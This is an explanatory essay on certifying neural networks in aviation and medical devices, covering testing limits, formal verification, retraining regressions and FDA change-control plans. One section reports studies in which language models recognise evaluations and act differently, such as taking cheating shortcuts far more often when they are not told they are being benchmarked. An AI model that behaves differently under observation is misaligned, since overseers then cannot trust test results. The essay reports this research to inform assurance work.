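How much these gaps matter depends on the assurance level. The runway-sign researchers considered three versions of their detector, all built around the same kind of network.

| Version | What it does | Level | How far the researchers got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's aid | Reads signs aloud to the pilot | D | Found that one network can meet the objectives |
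| Automatic brake | Warns the pilot at signs such as "do not enter", then brakes | C | Built two networks and a program that compares them |
| Autonomous taxiing | Helps an aircraft steer itself | B or A | Left for future work |

Dmitriev and colleagues found that existing standards were enough for the pilot's aid. They generated about 1,000 synthetic images with a flight simulator, kept 500, and set aside 30 percent of those for testing. They added about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network exceeded 99 percent on the combined test set. They linked tests to requirements by putting the test images in folders named after the requirement they covered, and colleagues confirmed that every requirement had at least one test.

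This result is useful, but it holds mostly because the standard does not require developers of level D software to produce low-level requirements or measure structural coverage. Once the researchers had classed the trained network as low-level requirements, the traceability problem no longer affected compliance, though it remained unsolved. The standard allows this because a failure at level D is minor. The pilot can still see the sign and is still in charge of the aircraft.

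At level C, developers must provide evidence about the low-level requirements and show that their tests run every statement in the code. The researchers first listed four possible substitutes for this evidence: two different networks in place of one, neuron coverage, large numbers of simulated scenarios, and an alarm for unusual neuron activity in flight. They chose two networks for the automatic brake, and *Runway Sign Classifier* reports that they built it.

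Different people developed the two networks, using different designs, different programming languages and images from different flight simulators. A comparison program marks the output as invalid if the networks disagree about the type of sign or place it in clearly different parts of the image. Aviation already allows engineers to build a level C function from two level D components in this way, provided the components are independent.

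The researchers analysed 23 further objectives for level C. They met 14 directly and covered 4 by testing the network model instead of the final code. They relied on the two-network design for the other 5, which include tracing the low-level requirements upward, measuring how well the tests cover those requirements, and statement coverage. The second network does not repair the broken links, but the researchers argue that it makes them acceptable.

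That depends on the two networks not making the same mistake. Luettig and colleagues note that nobody has shown how to prove such independence for learned components. Two networks trained on simulated airports may both fail on something that neither simulator renders well. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also allows no reduction in level just because a learned component is part of a larger system. On a plain reading, each network in the automatic brake would then need its own level C evidence.

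The comparison is also fairly loose. The program divides the area where the two networks' boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and accepts any result above 0.32. Two boxes of equal size pass even if one is shifted sideways by half its width, since the result is one third. The researchers chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time, rather than deriving it from how far apart the boxes could be before the aircraft was in danger.

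The requirements for the image sets contain another gap. The researchers tagged each image with the conditions it showed and wrote a tool that charts how many images cover each condition, which restores traceability for the data. However, the listed distances run only from 10 to 16 metres, while the original requirement extended to 75 metres. The chart includes only listed conditions, so it can look complete even when required conditions are missing from the list. This does no harm in a demonstration with arbitrary numbers, but a reviewer of a real product would have to find such an omission by reading the requirements.

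Marking the output as invalid when the networks disagree is not enough for autonomous taxiing, because an aircraft without a pilot must still act. In an aircraft with the automatic brake, the pilot can look out of the window.

### A simple monitor around the network

The main reply is that engineers don't have to trust the network. They can run a small conventional program beside it that watches for danger and, when it detects any, switches to a simple, safe action. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and aviation has an industry standard for it, ASTM F3269. The monitor checks the aircraft's situation against a written rule rather than comparing two networks.

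The braking rule from the start of the chain is such a monitor. Suppose a network steers an aircraft around an airport by reading signs. A separate program takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, the holding lines from a map and the clearance from the controller's messages. If the aircraft is moving, is within 10 metres of a line and has no clearance, the program applies the brakes, whatever the network outputs. Engineers can trace that rule to a requirement and give it full coverage with four tests. The monitor then has to meet the high assurance level, and less depends on the network.

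This is the most practical approach available for many learned components. It applies existing standards where they work well and reduces how much engineers must prove about the network through statistical testing or formal methods.

But the monitor works only if its inputs are accurate. Luettig and colleagues mention pilots' reports of satellite navigation failing without warning, and a wrong position would put the holding line in the wrong place. There must also be a safe action to switch to. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but a lander descending to the Moon can't stop and wait for help. Luettig and colleagues add that for many learned functions, it is hard to build a backup that works differently. Engineers would have had little reason to use a network if a simple program could do the job nearly as well.

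Some engineers would rather have the monitor detect inputs unlike those the network was trained on. The network's own confidence scores are a poor guide because they can be unreliable on such inputs. Luettig and colleagues tried another method in a system that uses electrical behaviour to identify which lamp is plugged into an aircraft. If the system mistakes another device for a lamp and powers it, it could start a fire, which they class as catastrophic. They therefore added a second network that compresses each measurement and then rebuilds it. A large error in the rebuilt version suggests that the device is unfamiliar. This may well catch many mistakes, but the monitor is now a learned component too, with parameters that nobody can trace to a requirement.

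A conventional monitor avoids this only if someone can define the unsafe condition in terms that ordinary software can measure. "Do not cross this line without clearance" is easy to write as a rule, but "brake if the network has misread the sign" is not, because the monitor would need a correct reading of the sign to compare with the network's. If an airport closes a taxiway in the morning and puts up a temporary sign, for example, the closure isn't on the map. The monitor therefore has no rule about it, and the network is the only component on the aircraft that can detect the sign.

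## How much can testing prove about a learned system?

When a neural network is the only component on an aircraft that can detect a temporary sign, engineers need to know how often it misses one. They can't learn this by reading its parameters, but they can show it signs and count how many it misses. How much this proves depends largely on how many signs they show it.

### Three divided by p

Suppose the network misses a sign with probability *p*, and each test is independent of the others. It gets one test right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A poor network can have a lucky run, so testers need *n* to be large enough to make luck a poor explanation. The usual standard is 95 percent confidence, which means that a network with failure probability *p* would pass all *n* tests at most 5 percent of the time:

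(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). The top of that fraction is about −3. For small *p* the bottom is almost exactly −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Testers need about 3,000 tests without a miss to claim that the network misses fewer than one sign in a thousand. With one miss, they need about 4,700 tests in total. The runway-sign researchers' test set had roughly 200 images, so even a perfect score would only support a claim that the network misses fewer than about 1.5 percent of signs.

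| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Failure-free testing needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 failure in 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials | Depends on the trial |
| Under 77 injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | About nine weeks for 100 cars |
| Under 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars |
| Under 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years for one system |

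In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 injury and death rates of American drivers as a benchmark for self-driving cars. They assumed that 100 cars would drive day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

A large company could cover the 275 million miles in under seven weeks with a fleet of 10,000 cars. But cars exactly as safe as human drivers would, on average, be involved in three deaths over that distance, and would have only a 5 percent chance of finishing without one. They would have to be more than four times as safe as human drivers to have an even chance of passing. Once deaths occur, testers have to estimate the death rate from them, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that getting within 20 percent of the true rate would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths.

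Civil aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this limit leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Such a fleet flies roughly 100 million hours in that time, about a thirtieth of the roughly 3 billion hours the test would take.

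### Why regulators look at the development process

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined possible ways around these numbers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to extrapolate from the failure rate, which falls along a fairly regular curve as programmers fix the bugs that testing reveals. In one program they examined, the rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. On the same curve, the program would need 23 fixes to be safe enough for a life-critical job, and the last of those bugs would take hundreds of thousands of years to show up. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, so the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years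 of running.

Another way around this limit is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testers could measure the rate of shared failures directly, but that would take as long as testing the whole system. The two-network sign detector has the same weakness.

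Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely have to act and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers would wait only about 16 days on average to see a failure, even at life-critical failure rates. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though this is unlikely to be practical in every case. He also warns that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

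A frozen image network may qualify for this exception, but every test image needs a correct label. A computer that runs the network on 1,000 images a second would get through three billion in five weeks. Labeling them at ten seconds each would take one person about 950 years of nonstop work. A simulator can supply labels automatically, but then the result depends on how closely its images resemble real airports.

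Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by a different argument. They show that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds of a thousand more. Confidence that the program will run for a million hours has to come from something other than the test.

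In aviation, confidence in software comes from the development process. The one-in-a-billion limit does not cover software faults. The guidelines that preceded DO-178C stated that methods for estimating software error rates were not trustworthy enough to use, and called for evidence of good practice instead. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

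Littlewood and Strigini thought the aviation approach was also insufficient. If a development method has succeeded in *n* projects out of *n*, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give a 92 percent chance, which is far too low for a life-critical system.

Process evidence doesn't prove ultra-high reliability even for ordinary software, but it does give engineers specific reasons to expect few remaining faults, because they have read the code, traced it to requirements and investigated lines that no test ran. Civil aviation also has an excellent safety record with software built this way. Engineers can get little of this evidence for a learned component, and they have few earlier projects to learn from, so they have to rely mostly on test results. That may be enough for the pilot's aid that reads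 signs aloud, but for a network that steers the aircraft, testing would have to supply nearly all the evidence that the failure rate is one in a billion rather than one in a few thousand.

### What the tests have to be like

Even the modest claims in the table hold only if the test inputs resemble those the system receives in use, the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and it behaves in tests as it does in use.

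It is hard to make test conditions resemble actual use because a program's reliability depends on where people use it. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of operating systems, which fail much more often at some sites than others. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict how reliable it would be in another. For a neural network that uses a camera, the environment includes details few people would think to record, such as faded paint or a wet lens.

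Even an honest random sample can miss rare failures. Suppose one sign in 10,000 is temporary and the network misses all of the temporary ones. A tester who picks 3,000 signs at random has a 74 percent chance of picking no temporary ones, in which case the network can pass. The claim that it misses fewer than one sign in a thousand may even be true as an average over all airports. But if one airport puts up temporary signs for a month of construction, the network will miss every one of them.

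Testers can sample each combination of conditions separately. With five kinds of weather, four times of day and ten types of sign, there are 200 combinations, and 3,000 tests of each makes 600,000. That is feasible with a simulator, but it only covers conditions somebody listed.

Testers can easily lose independence between trials without noticing. A camera that takes ten pictures a second collects 3,000 in five minutes of taxiing, but they all show the same airport in the same light, so they are much closer to one trial than to 3,000. Simulated pictures can also lack independence because they can share a flaw, since one simulator draws all its rain with the same software.

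Testers also have to restart the failure-free run after any change to the system. A bad fix can make a program much less reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. Retraining can alter parameters throughout a network, so testers can't limit the new tests to the part that changed.

The remaining condition is that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. This hardly needed stating for older software, such as a braking rule, which has no way to recognise a test. Some language models can recognise tests, and outside observers may find it hard to tell how this affects the models' behaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

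Developers have begun to measure models' awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, discusses the AI company Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three other recent models. The post complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A reviewer would need both estimates to correct a test result.

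The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better or worse when they can tell they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The study took a few days and covered one environment, and its author calls it very tentative.

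*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the scores substantially in opposite directions. This may be compatible with the Fable result, because the line added there also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

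More tests can't fix this. If a model cheats in 7 percent of the tests it recognises and 34 percent of the time elsewhere, running a million recognisable tests will only make the 7 percent estimate more precise. In the OpenAI comparison, the models did better in real use than in tests, so the error was on the safe side, but a regulator can't count on that for the next model.

### Proof instead of samples

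Engineers can use mathematical proof instead of testing a sample of inputs. They state a property that the output must have for every input in some region, and a program called a verifier tries to prove it. If the verifier succeeds, the proof covers every input in the region, including those nobody tested.

A tiny network with one input, *x*, between 0 and 1, and two neurons shows how this works. Neuron *a* outputs *x*. Neuron *b* outputs *x* − 0.5, or zero if that would be negative. The network outputs *a* − *b*, and engineers want to prove that this output never exceeds 0.6.

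The verifier begins with the ranges of *a* and *b*. Since *a* lies between 0 and 1 and *b* between 0 and 0.5, *a* − *b* can't be more than 1. This bound is too loose to prove the property, because it combines the largest *a* with the smallest *b*, and the two never occur together. The verifier then splits the problem at *x* = 0.5, above which *b* is positive. Below that point *b* is zero, so the output equals *x* and is at most 0.5. Above it the output is *x* − (*x* − 0.5), which is always 0.5. The property holds in both halves and therefore for every *x*. Each additional neuron can double the number of cases, so large networks are much harder to verify.

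The classic example is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One version uses 45 networks, each with about 13,000 parameters and only five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. In 2017 researchers used a solver called Reluplex to prove properties of these networks. One is that if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that the way is clear. Testing 100 values of each input would take ten billion tests per network and still leave the values in between unchecked.

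Goodloe wrote that these methods worked very well on small examples but were hard to scale up. They have since improved a great deal. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that organisers of the July 2026 competition for such tools set 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. By contrast, the network in the sentence-classification benchmark had about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. Large language models commonly have more than a thousand times as many parameters as the image classifier.

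Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one, and it includes problems designed to test the verifiers. An AI coding assistant wrote the second-place tool, Vibecheck, for its developers over two months. Rounding can also cause errors. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification methods implicitly assume exact arithmetic, while a computer running the network rounds its numbers, so a result very close to the limit can change from one computer to another.

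### The right property

A larger difficulty is that engineers have few properties worth proving about networks that interpret images or language. The popular choice is local robustness, which means that small changes to a given image do not change the network's answer. If *x*₀ is the original image, *N* is the network and δ is the largest change allowed, then

*N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*₀) whenever ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ δ

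Proving robustness is useful against tampering and camera noise, but the formula doesn't require *N*(*x*₀) to be correct. A network that answered "no sign" to every image would be perfectly robust. Each proof also applies only to the neighbourhood of one image. If engineers prove robustness around 3,000 images, they still have a sample of 3,000, and its value depends on how they chose the images.

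Proving that a system has a property doesn't show that it was the right property to prove. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ. The ACAS Xu proof doesn't cover a sensor that reports the wrong distance. A proof that the Mars Polar Lander met its written requirements would not have saved it, because those requirements left out the jolt from its legs.

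Engineers could write useful properties for ACAS Xu because they already knew how to build collision avoidance by conventional means. They have no comparable definition of a temporary sign or, in Goodloe's example, a hummingbird. So formal proof is most useful for roughly the same functions as a conventional run-time monitor, and engineers still have to rely on tests for the rest.

### Where testing is enough

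Testing alone can justify relying on a learned function if a failure rate of about one in 1,000, or perhaps one in 10,000, is acceptable and the conditions of use stay close to those of the tests. Similarly, according to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s never allowed engineers to assume that ordinary safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support that figure. Plants that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

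The pilot's aid and a tool that sorts old photographs can both meet this standard. Testing may also be enough where a machine replaces people who make frequent mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini note that in robotic surgery, a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the existing risk. If people get a task wrong once in a hundred attempts, about 300 trials without an error would show that a machine does better, provided the trials are as difficult as the real work.

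Whether a failure rate is tolerable also depends on how often the system is used. A rate just under one in 1,000 may be tolerable for a system that runs ten times a day, but a chatbot with the same rate and a million conversations a day would fail nearly 1,000 times daily.

Testing alone can't show that a network is reliable enough to be the only protection against a catastrophe, as when it steers an aircraft without a pilot. Engineers can reduce the reliability required of the network by adding a monitor. If the network fails on one occasion in 10,000 and the monitor misses one danger in 100,000, both will fail together about once in a billion occasions, and testers would need about 330,000 failure-free trials instead of three billion. This works only if the failures are independent. Independence is more plausible for a camera network and a monitor that uses satellite navigation than for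 two camera networks, but it remains an engineering judgement.

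## Does an approval stay valid when the model or its surroundings change?

When reviewers accept that a network and its monitor fail independently, they judge one version of a system under the conditions they know about. Developers later change the system, and the airports and hospitals that use it change too. Engineers have two routines for keeping an approval valid for ordinary software.

In configuration control, engineers record exactly which version the reviewers approved, and nobody may change it without a logged request and a decision. In change-impact analysis, engineers work out what a change could affect and retest that part.

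Suppose engineers decide that the automatic brake should act 15 metres before a holding line instead of 10. A programmer changes one number. Traceability links connect that number to its requirement and four tests, so engineers update these and rerun the tests. They also retest any other module that uses the brake command, such as the cockpit warning light. The module that records fuel use doesn't depend on the command, so its old test results still count. Engineers can miss a connection, for instance when two modules share memory, so they usually rerun some general tests as well. The amount of work is still roughly proportional to the size of the change.

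### Why retraining affects everything

Suppose the sign detector misses temporary signs, so its developers add 200 pictures of them to the training data and retrain the network. Retraining can alter parameters throughout the network, and engineers can't trace those parameters to particular behaviours, so they have to assume the change could affect anything the detector does. Restricting the training to the last few layers doesn't help much, because every output passes through those layers.

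Developers can still compare the two versions by running both on the same cases. In this invented example with 10,000 cases, the old model makes 500 errors and the new one makes 450.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 9,300 | 200 |
| **Old model wrong** | 250 | 250 |

The new model fixed 250 errors and introduced 200. A reviewer who sees only that the error rate fell from 5 percent to 4.5 percent will approve the change as a modest improvement. But if the 200 new errors all involve "do not enter" signs at night, the aircraft has a hazard it didn't have before. Pilots may also have learned where the old detector was weak, and that experience won't prepare them for the new mistakes.

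Researchers call the 200 cases negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures them as a share of all cases, which here is 200 ÷ 10,000, or 2 percent. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides that rate by the new model's error rate. Here that is 2 ÷ 4.5, so about 44 percent of the new model's errors are on cases the old model got right.

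Real updates can be much worse than this. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of several language models. Version 3 of the Qwen model scored 2.1 percentage points higher than version 2.5 on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, but it got wrong 365 of the 1,245 questions that version 2.5 had answered correctly. Both versions got most of the questions wrong, so some of version 2.5's right answers were probably lucky guesses. On school mathematics problems, where both versions were far more accurate, version 3 got wrong only 31 of the 1,196 problems that version 2.5 had solved.

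Developers would need less retesting if they could predict which answers will flip. They might, for example, recheck only the cases where the old model was unsure. Sheng and Lu found that this works fairly well for multiple-choice questions but less well for mathematics and programming. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that, in extreme cases, image classifiers also get wrong what they had previously got right with high confidence. So developers have to retest everything, and then someone has to read the flips. Reading 200 cases is manageable, and it may be the closest equivalent to change-impact analysis for a learned component, but it only reveals flips in the test set.

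### Four kinds of change

Retraining by the owner is the easiest change to control, because the owner has both versions and the data, and can delay deployment. Configuration control applies without much adjustment, provided it covers the training data and settings as well as the network, but it doesn't show how the change affects the model's behavior. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which developers add new data to the old and train again from the same starting model. The new model is more accurate, but it has a high rate of negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

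When an outside supplier issues an update, the owner of the approved system may not control the timing. The usual safeguards are a contract that requires notice, a fixed version number and an acceptance test before the new version is used. These fail if the supplier withdraws the old version before the buyer has finished testing, or changes something without giving it a new version number. Sheng and Lu point out that changes to a model's standing instructions, or to the software around it, can also turn right answers into wrong ones.

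A buyer also has less information about a model than its owner does. The warning signs that Sheng and Lu tested require access to a model's internal values, so they studied only models whose parameters anyone can download. They also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model. In three trials of their comparison signals, this produced a clear net gain only once, of three programming problems out of 164. In the other two, the switch lost about as many correct answers as it gained, or slightly more.

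Drift is harder to notice because the approved file stays the same. Configuration control doesn't detect that a hospital has bought a new scanner or an airport has repainted its signs. Detecting drift requires monitoring the system in service, such as through the yearly review that McLarney and colleagues wanted at NASA. A program can detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing their statistics with those of the training data. That comparison fails when the inputs look normal but the right answer has changed, as when doctors revise the definition of a disease. To detect that, someone has to establish the right answers for recent cases, which may take months.

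The last kind of change is learning in operation. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* warns that it could make a device diverge from the version regulators reviewed. Configuration control could treat each adjustment of the parameters as a new version, but nobody could review the outputs that changed with each version if there were hundreds a day. Each hospital could also end up with a different model. Engineers can forbid such learning, or set limits on it in advance and have software test each adjustment against them.

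### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed approach to planned changes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency's rules are based on the assumption that a device will stay largely as it was when FDA evaluated it. A manufacturer generally has to make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that wants to retrain its model every few months would therefore have to make repeated submissions.

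FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes when it first applies, and FDA approves them along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without asking again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

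- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it must reach. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and they must stay within the device's intended use.
- The modification protocol gives the method for each change. It covers how the maker will collect data and keep test data separate, how it will retrain, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will install the update and inform users.
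- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

If a new version fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record it and leave the old version in place. The maker should also compare each new version with both the previous one and the original. The comparison with the original catches gradual decline. Without it, if each version were allowed to be two points worse than the one before, five updates could lower the device's accuracy by ten points without any of them failing.

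One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies it detects stays within a stated margin of the original. If the retrained model passes, the maker updates the label, tells users and releases the model. If the maker finds that the new model can also predict instability before it starts, the maker needs a new submission to advertise that ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

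This test has the same weakness as the averages in the invented example. Suppose the old model caught 900 of 1,000 emergencies and the new one also catches 900, but 40 of those are different patients. The new model would pass with a margin of two points, even if the 40 patients it now misses all have the same heart condition. FDA asks makers which high-risk groups they will test separately, and whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on the new model and report clinically meaningful differences. These questions could reveal the problem, but the guidance that recommends them isn't binding.

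FDA also leaves part of the review to the maker, which runs the tests on its own product and keeps the records. FDA doesn't intend to re-examine changes made under an approved plan. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and FDA can seek its seizure once someone notices the departure.

### A plan in use

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe an update made under such a plan. The program, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Version 1 used only chest scans. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When those details are missing, the program uses version 1.

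The researchers, some of whom work for the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 detected 44.6 percent of those cases, up from 41.0 percent for version 1, and correctly cleared 88.0 percent of the other patients, up from 86.6 percent. The plan required confidence that neither figure had fallen by 10 points or more, and version 2 easily met that requirement.

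The published percentages imply that the two versions disagreed on ten patients, with version 2 right about eight and version 1 about two. That is an improvement, and ten cases are few enough for a doctor to review each one. But the 10-point margin was generous. A version that detected 35 percent of cases instead of 41 could have met it in a large enough trial. The company also used the same 300 patients it had used to validate version 1. This made the comparison precise, but reusing them for every later version would weaken the test, as it did for the sign detector.

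Few manufacturers have taken this route. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024, or 16.7 percent. The low number is not surprising, since FDA didn't finish its guidance until that December. But *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported in May that newer research also found most makers of AI devices don't use the plans, which the researchers called a "missed opportunity". Neither study shows how many makers with a plan have used it to change anything.

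Regulators are nevertheless extending the idea. FDA (2025) issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025, and FDA has also drafted guidance on such plans for medical devices in general. An international forum of device regulators finalized principles for adopting these plans in August 2026, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The same month, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale. A company that builds a device on another company's language model would have difficulty writing a plan made of a few specific, testable changes, because it doesn't know what the next version of the model will change.

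Aviation has started more cautiously. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the first version of the standard that the SAE and EUROCAE committee is drafting will cover only frozen models that developers trained on labelled examples. FDA is willing to consider devices that update themselves, and advises their makers to set clear limits on the updates. Freezing a model stops it from learning in operation but doesn't prevent drift, and can make drift worse because the model can't adapt when an airport changes.

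### Is this ordinary maintenance?

Many software engineers would say none of this is new. They already number every version, monitor it in service, set alarm thresholds, and return to the previous version when something goes wrong. This routine suits a frozen network well because the network is a file. Engineers can store an exact copy of every version and restore it in minutes, which they can't do with a worn engine part. FDA also asks makers whether they have criteria for rolling back an update.

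This is a good reply where mistakes do little harm and people soon notice them, as with a tool that sorts photographs. It is less reliable elsewhere because the alarm usually tracks an average, which can improve even as new errors appear. In the invented example, the error rate fell from 5 percent to 4.5 percent, so an alarm set at 6 percent would not go off while the 200 new errors reached users.

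Rare failures also take longer to detect. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases a day and people check 100 of them. If its error rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent, the checkers will probably notice within days. But if the update introduced a dangerous error in one case in 10,000, the error will occur about every ten days and the checkers will see it only about every 100 days, so it could easily cause an accident before they find it.

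Rolling back to the old version works when the update caused the problem. When the cause is drift, conditions have changed since the old version was approved, so it may be just as wrong as the new one. The owner then has to switch the system off, restrict its use or retrain it, and retraining means testing all of its behaviour again.

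## How is aviation certification being changed to admit machine learning?

Aviation regulators avoid some of this retesting by accepting only frozen models for now, but they still need a way to judge the first version. In the United States, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulations require manufacturers to show that each aircraft system does its intended job and that its failures do not create an unacceptable hazard. Those regulations apply to any software, however it was produced, and in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024), the FAA expects them to be adequate for frozen models. But it considers its existing software guidance inadequate, because that guidance relies on traceability that engineers can't provide for a neural network. This leaves the FAA without a settled method for deciding whether to approve a neural network, although it has the legal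 authority to do so.

EASA, the FAA's European counterpart, had the same gap and started working on it earlier. When it published its first AI roadmap in February 2020, it was already developing a method with a company that wanted to put neural networks in aircraft.

### From a V to a W

Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight control software, ran two joint projects with EASA between July 2019 and May 2021, one on a system that guides landings by camera and one on a system that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting development process. The report does not bind EASA, but the agency's later guidance and the planned industry standard both follow the same outline.

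Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to design to code, then up the right side as they test the code, the subsystems and the whole system. With a neural network, nobody writes detailed requirements and turns them into code at the bottom of the V. EASA and Daedalean replaced that step with training and a check of the trained model, which turns the V into a W.

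Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft. Engineers first define the operating domain, perhaps daylight flight above 150 metres, and require the system to spot a small aircraft two kilometres away. (These numbers are invented.) They then use these to set requirements for the image data, which must include low sun, snow on the ground, and aircraft seen against both hills and sky.

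In the data management step, the developers collect and label the images and divide them into three sets: one to train networks, one to choose between them, and one to test the chosen network. Before any training starts, they decide how they will measure errors, which network designs they will try, how they will pick one, and which computers and software they will use. Deciding this early makes it harder to choose an error measure later because it makes the results look good. They then train and compare networks and select the best one.

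The middle peak of the W is the verification of that one trained network on the test images. Engineers look at where it fails and pass those cases to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft. They also have to show that the network generalises, meaning that it will do about as well on new images as on the test images. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants applicants to put a number on this. In a simple version, *n* independent test images come from the same conditions as real use, and engineers can then say with 95 percent confidence that

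true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(1.5 ÷ *n*)

With 10,000 images, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to a tenth of that takes a million images. Such a bound is useful for a pilot's aid, but it can't show a failure rate near one in a billion. It also assumes that the engineers did not use the test images to choose the network. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on the same set can invalidate the guarantee. The runway-sign researchers took that risk when they repeatedly corrected and retested their detector.

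The second half of the W covers running the network on the aircraft's own computer. Engineers usually train a network on powerful machines and then convert it to run on a smaller one, for example by storing each parameter with fewer digits. They have to check the converted network's running time and memory use, as they would for any software, and measure its accuracy again, because a network that spotted 99 aircraft out of 100 before conversion might spot only 97 afterwards.

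Independent checkers then review the data and the learning. They confirm that the engineers used each set of images only for its proper purpose and that the images match the requirements. This review is meant to find omissions such as the missing distances in the runway-sign detector's image requirements. Ordinary tests of the whole system against its requirements complete the W-shaped process.

The W-shaped process restores a weaker form of traceability. An auditor can trace a requirement about snow to a set of snowy images, and then to the version of the network that was trained on them. The auditor still can't find the parameters that deal with snow, or rule out that the network has learned something else from those images.

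### A standard that keeps slipping

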